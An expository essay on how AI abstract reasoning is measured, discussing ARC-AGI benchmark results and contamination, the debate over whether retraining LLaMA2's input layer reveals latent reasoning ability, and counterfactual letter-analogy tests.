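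In 2025 the foundation introduced ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles in the same format. It keeps 120 private puzzles for the contests and another 120 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models. Those models run on their owners' computers, so testing them carries some risk of a leak. Before release, two to ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that people can solve the puzzles without training, but not that an average person would solve them all.

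### From program search to language models

The first public contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and the winner solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles. Most of the best entries used program search, and scores rose only slowly over the next several years, as *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) recounts. In program search, people first write a set of operations on grids, such as "rotate", "recolour" or "crop to the largest shape". A computer then tries sequences of these operations until it finds one that turns every example input into the right output. With 100 operations, there are 100 million sequences of four and a trillion sequences of six, so the search succeeds only if a short sequence of the available operations expresses the rule.

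ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during the 2024 contest. The first-prize team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5 percent with *test-time training*, which means fine-tuning a neural network during the test on the examples from the puzzle it is about to solve. Three examples are very few to train on, so a system can make more exercises from them. It can hide one output at a time and practise predicting it from the other two examples. Rotations and reflections give eight versions of each exercise, or 24 in all, and swapping colours gives many more. The network then attempts the real test input, and the system can discard the changes to its weights before the next puzzle.

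In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 percent with about 170 times as much computation. o3 was an early *reasoning model*, a language model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in the model's training.

Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. The team NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24.03 percent, using test-time training. In December 2025 the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent, according to ARC Prize (2025). Other developers built software that made a language model improve its answers in repeated rounds. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists two systems of this kind. One has a model write rules in plain English, and with Grok-4 it solved 79.6 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 percent of ARC-AGI-2. The other,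 which writes Python programs and collects useful code in a library for later puzzles, scored 77.1 and 26.0 percent.

Both systems check each candidate rule against the examples. Since the examples include their outputs, a system can detect a wrong rule without access to the test answer, then revise the rule and try again. McCarthy's heating system lacked this kind of information about whether its action had worked.

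AI systems can now solve almost all the puzzles in both sets. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Ten of the models listed there scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so those puzzles no longer distinguish between them. Contest entries have to run offline on modest hardware, but they now score nearly as high. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the 85 percent target on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent.

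### Adaptation or preparation

All these systems adapt in some way to each puzzle. Program search and the Python system produce a new program, test-time training produces new weights, and a reasoning model changes only its temporary state. But each also relies heavily on knowledge or training from before it sees the puzzle. The people who wrote operations for program search could study the public puzzles first and use what they learned to build in skill. According to NVIDIA, NVARC started from a language model with four billion parameters (adjustable weights) and trained it on large numbers of artificial puzzles before the contest. In 2019 Chollet had advised against using tasks for which developers can generate new data at will, because they could get a good score by training on enough of it, but his own puzzles turned out to allow this too.

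NVARC's score alone doesn't show how much each ingredient contributed. Finding out would require running the system again without the artificial puzzles or without the test-time training. Some other systems come close to isolating adaptation. One of them, CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, has only 76,000 parameters. It starts with random weights for every puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes and gives an answer. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2. None of this skill came from practice on other puzzles, although the network's design includes some helpful assumptions about grids.

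Sharing information between puzzles seems to help a lot. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles together, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not the test answers. It scored 44 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The network therefore has to recombine familiar ideas, which is easier than discovering new ones. Faisal reports that by the end of 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69 percent on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, well above NVARC's winning score a year earlier. However, "from scratch" only means that the weights started out random, and such a network may still have trained on many artificial puzzles.

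Program search can still solve some puzzles without learning from data. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a search that uses no neural network and looks for the programs that describe the examples most compactly. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time for each. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, higher than either scored alone, so the two methods apparently solve somewhat different puzzles.

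The effect of work done during the test is easiest to see when the model stays the same. Google's Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31 percent of ARC-AGI-2, at 81 cents a puzzle. With refinement software from the company Poetiq, it solved 54 percent, at $31 a puzzle. The software has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and corrects errors, according to The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization*. The model had no further training, so the extra 23 points came from this work and the software's design, which also made each puzzle 38 times as expensive.

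Longer reasoning isn't always necessary, though. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro needed only 96 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

The improvement between generations of models was larger. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, about a year after Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent. Better training must account for much of this, but we can't tell from the scores whether it made the models better at working out new rules in general or more familiar with puzzles like these.

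Developers now combine many techniques in a single contest entry. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one example. Frieder compressed an open language model with 176 billion parameters to run on four graphics processors. Several copies of the model work on each puzzle separately, writing and testing programs, and another component then inspects and revises their solutions. One of the final submissions also used weights Frieder had improved through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The best submission scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard, and Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

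### Gemini and the colour code

ARC Prize found more direct evidence of familiarity when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. The data files store each puzzle as lists of digits from 0 to 9, but people normally see each digit as a conventional colour, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. ARC Prize's test software sent the model only the digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

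A model that assigned ten colours to ten digits at random would get both of these right once in 90 tries, and a model with no knowledge of the puzzles would have little reason to mention colours. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. This seems right, and it is unsurprising because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and many people have written about them.

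Chollet and colleagues suspect that the model benefited from familiarity with the public puzzles, which resemble the private ones. This would help even if the model had never seen the private puzzles or memorised their answers. A model can learn from the public puzzles that the digits represent colours, that touching cells often form an object, and that rules often involve symmetry, counting or filling in gaps. In Chollet's formula, this knowledge increases P and reduces GD, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence. It also improves the model's representational alignment, since a list of digits is easier to use once the model has learned that it depicts a coloured grid.

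Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the developers trained on ARC material deliberately, and cannot measure how much it helped. They also credit reasoning models with some real ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks, provided their training covered the general subject. The colour code is therefore good evidence that the puzzles were less new to Gemini 3 than their designers intended, but we can't infer from it what the model would have scored without that familiarity.

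### What a high score measures

Some critics say that ARC scores measure an aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The Decoder reports a similar objection to Poetiq's software, that it might be useless for anything except ARC. Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver is specialised, but that the larger system behind it is for general use. This is much like Chollet's distinction between a skill program and the intelligent system that produces it. Poetiq could support its claim by giving the larger system quite different tasks and testing the solvers it produces. Case and Danger did something similar when they adapted their search to rediscover equations in physics, biology and business from noisy data. Their results are evidence that the method is general, although they had to adapt it themselves.

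In his 2019 guidelines, Chollet recommended that a test come with evidence that its scores predict success at real-world tasks. For commercial language models there is some indirect evidence, because the reasoning models that improved at ARC also improved greatly at mathematics and programming competitions. But a contest entry built only for grid puzzles might score 90 percent and be unable to do anything else. As with chess, the same result can be good evidence of general ability in one test-taker and poor evidence in another. A score is better evidence when the system's training was more general and less of it concerned grid puzzles.

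More basically, nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system. Like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, and Chollet says that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. An ARC score is just the percentage of puzzles solved, with no deduction for priors or for experience before the test. Chollet proposes holding both roughly constant instead of measuring them. Everyone gets the same few examples, and only systems with similar priors should be compared.

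This works reasonably well for comparing two people, but not for comparing a person with a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. Applied strictly, his rule would disqualify nearly every currently top-ranked system.

ARC Prize reports what each system costs to run, and its contests allow only $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, according to its *Leaderboard*. These figures are useful, but Chollet's paper treats efficiency with computing as separate from efficiency with information. NVARC's 20 cents a puzzle doesn't include making artificial puzzles and training on them beforehand. Vakde suggests a comparison closer to the original idea that excludes language models and any system that relies on large amounts of artificial data or on built-in human knowledge of the puzzles.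 He argues that even ARC-AGI-1 is still far from solved under those restrictions. A contest that gave everyone the same training data would measure skill-acquisition efficiency better than the present rankings do, although the designers' own knowledge would still be hard to count.

The last problem is that a fixed test of novelty gradually becomes familiar. Secrecy protects the individual answers, but developers have studied the public puzzles for years and generated many more like them. Chollet and colleagues accept this and reply that benchmark designers have to keep adapting too. In 2024 Chollet proposed that general AI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, the series of tests matters more than any single one. The foundation retired ARC-AGI-2 from its official contests after 2026. It has introduced ARC-AGI-3, which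 uses interactive games, and plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

Replacing the test restores some novelty, but it also affects what a low score means. If designers look for tasks that people can do and AI can't, the first AI scores will be low partly because of that choice. Someone could equally collect tasks that are easy for computers and hard for people, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers without pen and paper, and people's low scores wouldn't show that they lack general intelligence. The series is good evidence about which human abilities AI still lacks, but weaker evidence about how intelligent an AI system is overall. Some early failures on a new format may also come from poor representational alignment.

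## A language model before and after its input layer is retrained

In 2023 researchers at the University of Auckland gave language models puzzles that require finding a rule in a few examples and applying it to a new case. The models did badly, and the researchers concluded that the models could not reason abstractly. Two years later Yun and colleagues took one of the same models, retrained only its first layer, and got near-perfect scores on some of the same puzzles. Both groups found low scores before retraining and disagree only about how to interpret them.

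### The case against abstract reasoning

For *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023), Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues assembled seven sets of puzzles and converted the visual ones into text. One set, RAVEN, resembles the matrix puzzles in IQ tests. In an example that Yun and colleagues print, the first row of a grid has a large, a medium and a huge lime square, and the second has a huge, a large and a medium yellow circle. The third has a medium white hexagon, a huge one and a gap. Each row uses one shape, one colour and all three sizes, so a large white hexagon belongs in the gap.

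Another set, ACRE, is about objects that may switch on a light. Suppose the light comes on for a brown cube, stays off for a yellow sphere, and comes on for the cube together with a blue cylinder. The cube is enough to explain the last result, so nobody can tell whether the cylinder would work alone, and the right answer is "undetermined". The other sets include ARC grids written as arrays of digits, lists of numbers that a hidden function has changed, and "pointer" puzzles, in which the first number gives the position of the number to copy.

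GPT-4, the strongest model overall, solved 11.9 percent of the ARC puzzles, 17.7 percent of the pointer puzzles and 51.4 percent of the list puzzles. It solved 69.7 percent of the RAVEN puzzles when it had eight answers to choose from; random guessing would solve 12.5 percent. LLaMA2-7b, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, scored 0.5 percent on ARC and 2.6 percent on RAVEN.

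Gendron and colleagues tried several ways to help the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference overall. When asked for a program that computes the rule, the models nearly always wrote code that ran, but it usually computed the wrong thing. The researchers concluded that the models understood the task but failed to recognise new abstract patterns.

Some of the scores make this hard to accept. Picking at random among ACRE's three answers would score about 33 percent. On the text version, LLaMA2 scored 1.4 percent, GPT-4 27.2 percent, and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, 37.1 percent, the highest of all. GPT-2 is unlikely to reason better than GPT-4. As Gendron and colleagues explain, a model that generates free text can score below chance by failing to give a valid answer, so the test partly measured whether models answered in the expected form.

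The software that extracts an answer from a model's text also affects the model's score. When Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on LLaMA2, it scored 21.8 percent on the pointer puzzles instead of 0, a gap they attribute to the choice of this software. Working code shows that a model can produce output in a required format, but not that it received the puzzle in a form it could use.

### Retraining the first layer

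LLaMA2's embedding layer is a table with a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. The layers above it, called transformer blocks, combine the lists from different tokens to predict the next token. Yun and colleagues froze the blocks and trained only the table, separately for each set of puzzles, going through the training examples up to 50 times. For comparison, they also adapted all the layers with LoRA, a standard method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's frozen ones.

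Before training, the model scored 12.9 percent on text RAVEN, almost exactly chance, and 26.4 percent on text ACRE, which is below chance. After training, the version with a new embedding layer did about as well as the version with LoRA, and both scored close to perfect on these two sets. Scores on ARC stayed low with either method. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the puzzles' difficulty and length, since three-quarters of them take up more than 2,000 tokens.

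The researchers then replaced the words with pictures. A small vision network, trained from random weights on 24,000 ACRE questions, turned each object into a list of numbers that LLaMA2 could take in place of a token. LLaMA2 stayed frozen, including its embedding layer. This combination scored 95.5 percent, while LLaMA2 without further training scored 26.4 percent when given accurate written descriptions of the same scenes. The combination also scored 97.5 and 86.5 percent on two test sets that differ systematically from the training data.

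The descriptions contained everything a solver needed, so the frozen model's earlier failure was not due to missing information. But the comparison changes both the input, from words to pictures, and the amount of training, from none to a lot. The vision network also received pictures already cut into separate objects. With whole pictures, the score fell to 75.8 percent.

LLaMA2, which dates from 2023, scored 1 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 collection in Yun and colleagues' test, but the best systems now solve nearly all of it. Their study is therefore little evidence of what current models can do, but it is useful for checking whether a model that fails a task lacks the ability to do it.

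### Three explanations for one failure

The table below is based on the assumptions that the ability is in the frozen layers and that a model passes the zero-shot test only if it has the ability and the input suits it.

| Ability in the frozen layers | Input | Zero-shot test | Test after retraining the input layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Aligned | Pass | Pass |
| Present | Not aligned | Fail | Pass, if training finds a suitable encoding |
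| Absent | Aligned | Fail | Fail, unless the new layer learns the task |
| Absent | Not aligned | Fail | Fail, unless the new layer learns the task |

The model should fail zero-shot in three of the four rows, and in one of those three it has the ability. A failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability when the input is more likely to be aligned with the model. Suppose a tester starts by giving the model a 50 percent chance of having the ability. If the input also has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, a failure lowers the probability of the ability to one third. If the tester is 90 percent sure that the input is aligned, a failure lowers it to one in eleven. Gendron and colleagues' conclusion therefore requires good evidence of alignment, and scores below chance are evidence against alignment.

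Yun and colleagues also tested MEWL, a set of puzzles about working out what new words mean, each with five possible answers. With a trained vision network, the average score rose from 40.6 to 69.8 percent, but the score on words for spatial relations was only 17.3 percent, slightly below chance. Exact symbolic descriptions of the objects, including their positions, didn't help with these words either. A different encoding might have worked, but this failure persisted after retraining, so it is better evidence that the frozen layers lacked something than a zero-shot failure would be.

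If the model passes after retraining, the result is harder to interpret. The frozen layers may have had a latent ability that the new input layer made usable, or the new layer may have learned the task itself.

### How much a new layer can learn

LLaMA2 has 32,000 different tokens, so its embedding layer contains

32,000 × 4,096 = 131,072,000

adjustable numbers, about 2 percent of the model. This is a lot of room for learning a puzzle. Most of it goes unused, however, because the puzzles affect a token's list only if they contain that token. If the RAVEN descriptions use, say, 100 different tokens, training on them shapes about 410,000 numbers.

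The layer also gives "large" the same list of numbers wherever it occurs and whatever words surround it. It therefore can't compare two shapes or detect that a row lacks a size, so the frozen blocks have to do this. The same limitation applied to the vision network in its best-known test, because it encoded each object separately. In another version, a single linear map turned a symbolic description of each object into a list of numbers, and the frozen model still got 91 percent on ACRE. The map processed one object at a time, so it could not determine which of several objects had switched on a light.

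So the frozen blocks must do much of the computation. This seems to support the idea that the ability was latent, though a network can combine inputs without having learned anything useful about reasoning. To find out whether LLaMA2's earlier training on text matters, we need to compare trained blocks with untrained ones.

*Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with GPT-2, which had learned only from text. The researchers froze its main layers and trained less than 0.1 percent of the weights, including the input and output layers, to classify images, evaluate mathematical expressions and sort proteins by shape. The model classified 98 percent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 91.7 percent for a frozen network with random weights, and it seemed to match networks fully trained on each task.

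That last result did not survive a closer look. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, showed that it depended on the learning rate, the size of the adjustment that training makes at each step. With a well-chosen rate for every network, they got these scores:

| Task | Frozen, random weights | Frozen, trained on text | Fully trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
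| Nested list operations | 38.9% | 46.1% | 57.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Small photographs | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% |
| Photographs, one pixel at a time | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% |

Earlier training on text helps on every task, so the frozen layers contain something reusable. But random networks reach most of the same score, and freezing the layers reduces performance. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the input layer. When Lu and colleagues added trainable parts one at a time, most of the improvement on handwritten digits came from adjusting *layer norms*, steps that rescale the network's signals. This raised the score from 23 to 96 percent, while training the input layer added only 2 points.

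### Abilities in a random network

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, went further by using no earlier training. They gave small transformers random weights, froze the blocks, and trained only the layers that encode the input and decode the output. These networks could add ten-digit numbers, check whether parentheses balance, and find an item in a long sequence, all with 100 percent accuracy. They also solved modular addition, which here meant adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 199.

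The networks still scored 100 percent on the first three tasks when only the input layer was trained, as in Yun and colleagues' text experiment. On modular addition, they got 68.3 percent of the training sums right but only 1.2 percent of new ones, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing. Training the input layer can therefore help a network memorise answers that it can't extend to new cases. Memorisation doesn't explain LLaMA2's high scores, because they come from puzzles outside the training set.

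A random network trained in this way memorised only about 5 percent of a set of arbitrary associations, while a fully trained network of the same size memorised 80 percent. Random networks trained on children's stories produced mostly grammatical text that made little sense. Zhong and Andreas think that training the outer layers steers the network into a small part of its possible activity where it already performs the right computation. This works for simple computations in wide networks. When they cut the width from 1,024 to 16, accuracy at addition fell from 100 to 26.6 percent.

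These results create a problem for the idea of a latent ability. A random network that adds correctly when its inputs are encoded the right way has, in some sense, been able to add all along. But a wide random network can perform so many computations that finding the right encoding may be most of what it takes to make the network add. If every computation that some encoding could bring out counts as an ability, the network has a great many abilities that nobody built into it, and the claim that LLaMA2 has a latent ability to reason is much less informative than it seems.

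Yun and colleagues could have tested this by training an embedding layer for a copy of LLaMA2 whose blocks had random weights, but they don't report such a test. If the copy also solved RAVEN and ACRE, the original model's near-perfect scores would be almost no evidence of what it had learned from text. If the copy failed, the case for a latent ability would be much stronger. The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that the random copy would do worse, but they don't show how much worse.

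### Measuring how much training adds

Another approach is to measure how much a model has to learn from the training examples before it succeeds. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to do this. Just before training on each example, one records how many bits it would take to encode the right answer, given the model's predictions. A confident, correct prediction takes almost none, and a blind guess among eight options takes 3 bits. Then

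excess description length = *B* − *n* × *L*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *B* is the total number of bits for their answers, and *L* is the average number of bits per answer that the finished model needs on new examples. The difference is roughly how much useful information about the task the model absorbed.

For example, suppose two models start by guessing at random on puzzles with eight options, which takes 3 bits per answer, and each trains on 1,000 puzzles. The first learns to solve them after 20 puzzles and then needs 0.1 bits per answer. Its total is 20 × 3 + 980 × 0.1 = 158 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves 58. The same calculation for the second, which takes 600 puzzles to reach 0.1 bits per answer, gives 1,740 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably needed only a hint, while the second had to learn much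 more.

Donoway and colleagues make the same point about the "before" scores, that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical in a zero-shot test. Yun and colleagues report accuracy before and after training, which can't distinguish the two models in this example. The new measure isn't decisive either, since a latent ability may still need a lot of training to find the encoding that brings it out. The measure also depends on the training method.

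A more direct way to limit what training can teach is to train very few numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a model called Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 76 to 91 percent. A course in arithmetic can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had nearly all of the ability. Some of the gain may be due to the form of its answers, because the paper also quotes another group's score of 88.2 percent on the same problems for the model without this training. But adjusting the 13 numbers also produced large gains on harder competition problems.

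Retraining LLaMA2's embedding layer changes 131 million numbers, too many to support such a strong conclusion. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that training a small share of the parameters distinguishes models that already have a hidden behaviour from models that lack it, but training too many removes this difference. This suggests repeating Yun and colleagues' experiment while training only a few percent of the embedding layer, and comparing RAVEN with a task that LLaMA2 could not already know.

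### Shuffled answers and eighty examples

Yun and colleagues ran one control to test what the new layer had learned. They first trained it on RAVEN puzzles with one shape in each picture, then briefly on two related kinds, one with shapes arranged in a two-by-two square and one with a small shape inside a larger one. With only 80 examples of the new puzzles, the model was competitive with one trained directly on all 8,000.

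Most of the layer's head start on the harder puzzles must have come from surface features, rather than from rules it had learned on RAVEN's simple puzzles. To check whether it had learned the rules, the researchers repeated the first stage with the answers shuffled among the puzzles, which left no rule to learn. The layer could still adjust to words such as "hexagon" and to the form of the answers. It then learned the harder puzzles almost as quickly as it had after training on the correct answers.

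The control shows what carried over to related puzzles, which may differ from what made the original ones solvable. The input layer may never have contained the rules because the frozen blocks supplied them, or it may have learned something that works only for single shapes. The result still weakens the most favorable interpretation of the 80 examples, that the model had learned an abstract rule and needed only a few cases to apply it elsewhere.

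It also affects a similar test by Gendron and colleagues. They adapted LLaMA2 to single-shape RAVEN with LoRA, and its score rose to 97.7 percent. Without further training, its score also rose from 7.3 to 55.7 percent on puzzles with four shapes and from 0 to 53.6 percent on those with one shape inside another. Despite the rise, Gendron and colleagues took the gap between these scores and 97.7 percent as evidence that the model had failed to generalise. Learning how to answer probably accounts for part of the rise, but that alone would bring the model only to chance, 12.5 percent.

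A defect in RAVEN makes all of these scores less informative. Its wrong options are altered copies of the right answer, usually with one feature changed, so the right answer tends to be the option most like the others. If seven options each differ from a large white hexagon in one way, a solver can pick out the hexagon without looking at the grid. Yun and colleagues say they know of RAVEN's defects and used the original version to match the earlier study. ACRE doesn't have this problem because it always offers the same three answers. The near-perfect scores there are therefore better evidence of reasoning about the examples.

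### Faults in the encoding of tokens

Later work gives a clear example of a poor encoding causing what looks like a failure of abstraction. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" Someone who has grasped the rule can apply it to any letters, but the transformers failed when the problems used symbols that were absent from the training data.

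Part of the reason is that the lists of numbers for the unused symbols had become almost identical. In these models, one table both encodes the input and helps to choose the output. Training pushes all the unused symbols away from being chosen, in much the same direction, and a standard technique called weight decay shrinks the differences between them. Lazić and colleagues prove that for one common training method, each step multiplies the distance between two such lists by at most

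1 − *η*(*λ* − *r*²*p*)

where *η* is the learning rate, *λ* is the strength of the weight decay, *r* limits the size of the network's internal signals, and *p* is the highest probability that the model gives to either symbol. Once the model has learned that these symbols never occur, *p* is close to zero and the distance shrinks. If it shrinks by a hundredth of a percent at each step, less than 1 percent of it remains after 50,000 steps.

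A model in this state can hardly distinguish "if U then V" from "if V then U", however well its other layers handle logic. Lazić and colleagues got the model to handle new symbols by preventing the collapse, training on more varied symbols, and adding a part that copies symbols from the input. The copying part matters because, apart from the encoding problem, models also have trouble outputting symbols they have never produced.

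This exact fault can't explain LLaMA2's trouble with RAVEN, whose descriptions use ordinary English words. It is also less clear in what sense these puzzles are in the wrong format, since LLaMA2 was trained on English. Perhaps its original encodings of "medium", "large" and "huge" make it hard for the blocks to treat the words as three points on a scale, and retraining rearranges those encodings. Nobody has shown that this happened, but researchers could look for it in the retrained table.

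*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), a separate study, reports that the middle layers of a language model tend to convert information about particular tokens into compact representations of rules that don't depend on the vocabulary, while the outer layers mostly preserve and pass on information. This fits the idea that the frozen blocks could apply a rule once the input reached them in the right form, but it doesn't show that LLaMA2 had the rules for RAVEN or ACRE.

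### Databases and thermostats

Yun and colleagues defend their interpretation with an analogy to older AI systems. A program that answers questions by applying logical rules to a database is about as clear a case of abstract reasoning in a machine as we have, yet it will fail if connected to a database in a different format. They argue that needing a particular format is "a consequence of, not an exception to, the system's abstraction". The rules can be abstract only because something else has already put the details of the world into a standard form.

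This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an abstract reasoner must work with any input, but it is less convincing as a description of the experiment. A programmer can write a converter between two databases without knowing the answer to any question people will ask of them. But Yun and colleagues trained their input layer on thousands of puzzles with the correct answers, so it could have learned part of the solution as well as the format. They acknowledge that tuning this layer may do more than re-represent the input. They also warn that success after tuning doesn't necessarily mean a model has acquired general abstract reasoning, and that a better theory is needed to distinguish such reasoning from mere alignment.

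The appeal to Dennett against zero-shot tests has another problem. Dennett's rich device responds to new surroundings through its own senses, whereas engineers had to retrain LLaMA2's first layer. In this respect, LLaMA2 is more like the plain thermostat. If its frozen blocks can handle words, pictures and symbols after a change of input layer, this suggests that they are an abstract, reusable component rather than a human-like mind.

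### Should a reasoner align its own inputs?

A defender of Gendron and colleagues can say that making sense of an unfamiliar format is part of general reasoning. Gendron and colleagues take from Chollet the standard that a system with broad generalization handles new situations "without human intervention". People don't need their eyes retrained before they can attempt a matrix puzzle. If LLaMA2 needs thousands of solved examples before it can make sense of the format, it lacks an ability that people have, even if its frozen layers can do the rest of the reasoning.

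This objection seems right about LLaMA2 as a whole system, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. It shows that the model can't adapt to the puzzle from a few examples, but leaves open whether the model grasps rules that a better input would bring out. A developer would fix a failure to adapt differently from a failure to grasp rules.

A language model could in principle use its context to align its own input, without any change to its weights. Gendron and colleagues found a little of this. GPT-4 did better on the list puzzles when the prompt contained more examples, reaching about 60 percent with 16. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested the ability more directly in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave models a long sequence of words produced by walking from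 square to neighbouring square. Inside the models, the lists of numbers representing these words gradually came to mirror the grid, so words on neighbouring squares had more similar lists.

The models then saw examples of a rule, such as matching each word with the word two squares below it, and had to apply it to another word. Open models got only about 40 percent right on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt simply stated each word's coordinates, some of them got more than 75 percent. They had encoded the grid and could often follow the rule, but they had trouble using that encoding for a new purpose. The table above leaves out the possibility that a model builds a suitable representation and then fails to use it. Leading reasoning models did better but were still unreliable.

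The original inference is still common. *A2RBench* (2026), a set of automatically generated puzzles, reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved 40.9 percent of them and that GPT-5's performance dropped by 17.7 percent when the puzzles used unfamiliar symbols. The paper attributes the low scores to failures of abstraction. The drop suggests that GPT-5 relied on familiar symbols, but a model that grasped the rules well and encoded the new symbols poorly would also do worse.

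### Human-like or reusable

Yun and colleagues end by asking why we want to know whether language models are abstract reasoners. We may want to know how much the models resemble people, or whether developers can easily use them as components for many purposes. Yun and colleagues doubt that the same experiments can answer both questions.

A test that compares models with people should let the model adapt, because people do, and should record how much help it needed. A person might solve their first RAVEN puzzle with no training, but LLaMA2 needed thousands of examples. That difference is more informative than LLaMA2's score before training (12.9 percent) or after it (near perfect). Chollet similarly proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires a skill.

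A developer has little reason to care whether a model resembles people. A company might want one model to process invoices from hundreds of suppliers, each with its own layout. Ideally the model would handle a new layout with no training, so zero-shot scores are directly relevant. If it can't, the company needs to know whether a new layout takes 80 labelled invoices or 8,000, and whether it can keep the same frozen model and swap only the input layer. Yun and colleagues' results are encouraging here, and the shuffled answers don't change that, because a head start saves the company money even if it comes only from familiar words.

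Claims about reasoning need a further test, and Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, recommend changing a puzzle in two ways and comparing the results. The first change alters the surface but keeps the rule, and a system that has grasped the rule should respond to it as before. The second keeps the surface but alters the rule, and the system's answers should change to match. They also recommend fixing the amount of computation, so that a system can't make up for a poor grasp of the rule by trying more answers.

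For the retrained LLaMA2, the second change might keep the same shapes and sizes but have the shapes in each row grow steadily from left to right instead of using every size once. If the frozen blocks can apply both rules, the new embedding layer should work for either, and the model should succeed without more training. If the embedding layer has instead learned the original task, the model should keep giving answers that fit the old rule. The first change would keep the rule and rename the sizes. A failure there could again come from either the reasoning or the encoding, unless the tester first checks that the model can use the new names.

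## The same puzzle in a different encoding

If *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become? Most people answer *ijl*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. The answer *ijd* also fits if the rule is to replace the last letter with *d*, but people seldom choose it. Hofstadter proposed such puzzles in 1985 as a simple setting for studying analogy. A tester can easily re-encode them by keeping the rule and replacing the alphabet with another sequence. Kim and Kim recommend this surface change, and psychologists and AI researchers have used it to argue about whether language models grasp abstract rules.

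### Letters in an unfamiliar order

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 letter puzzles with six kinds of rule, such as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled sequence. GPT-3 had no training on the task, but on most types of problem it beat the average of 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

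The alphabet is very common in the text that models train on, though, so GPT-3 may have relied on memory. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) proposed checking for this with "counterfactual" tasks, which change a convention that a task normally assumes. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine it is 100. Someone with a general method of adding can do both sums, while someone who has memorised ordinary sums will get the second one wrong. GPT-4 and the other models tested usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but worse than on the normal ones.

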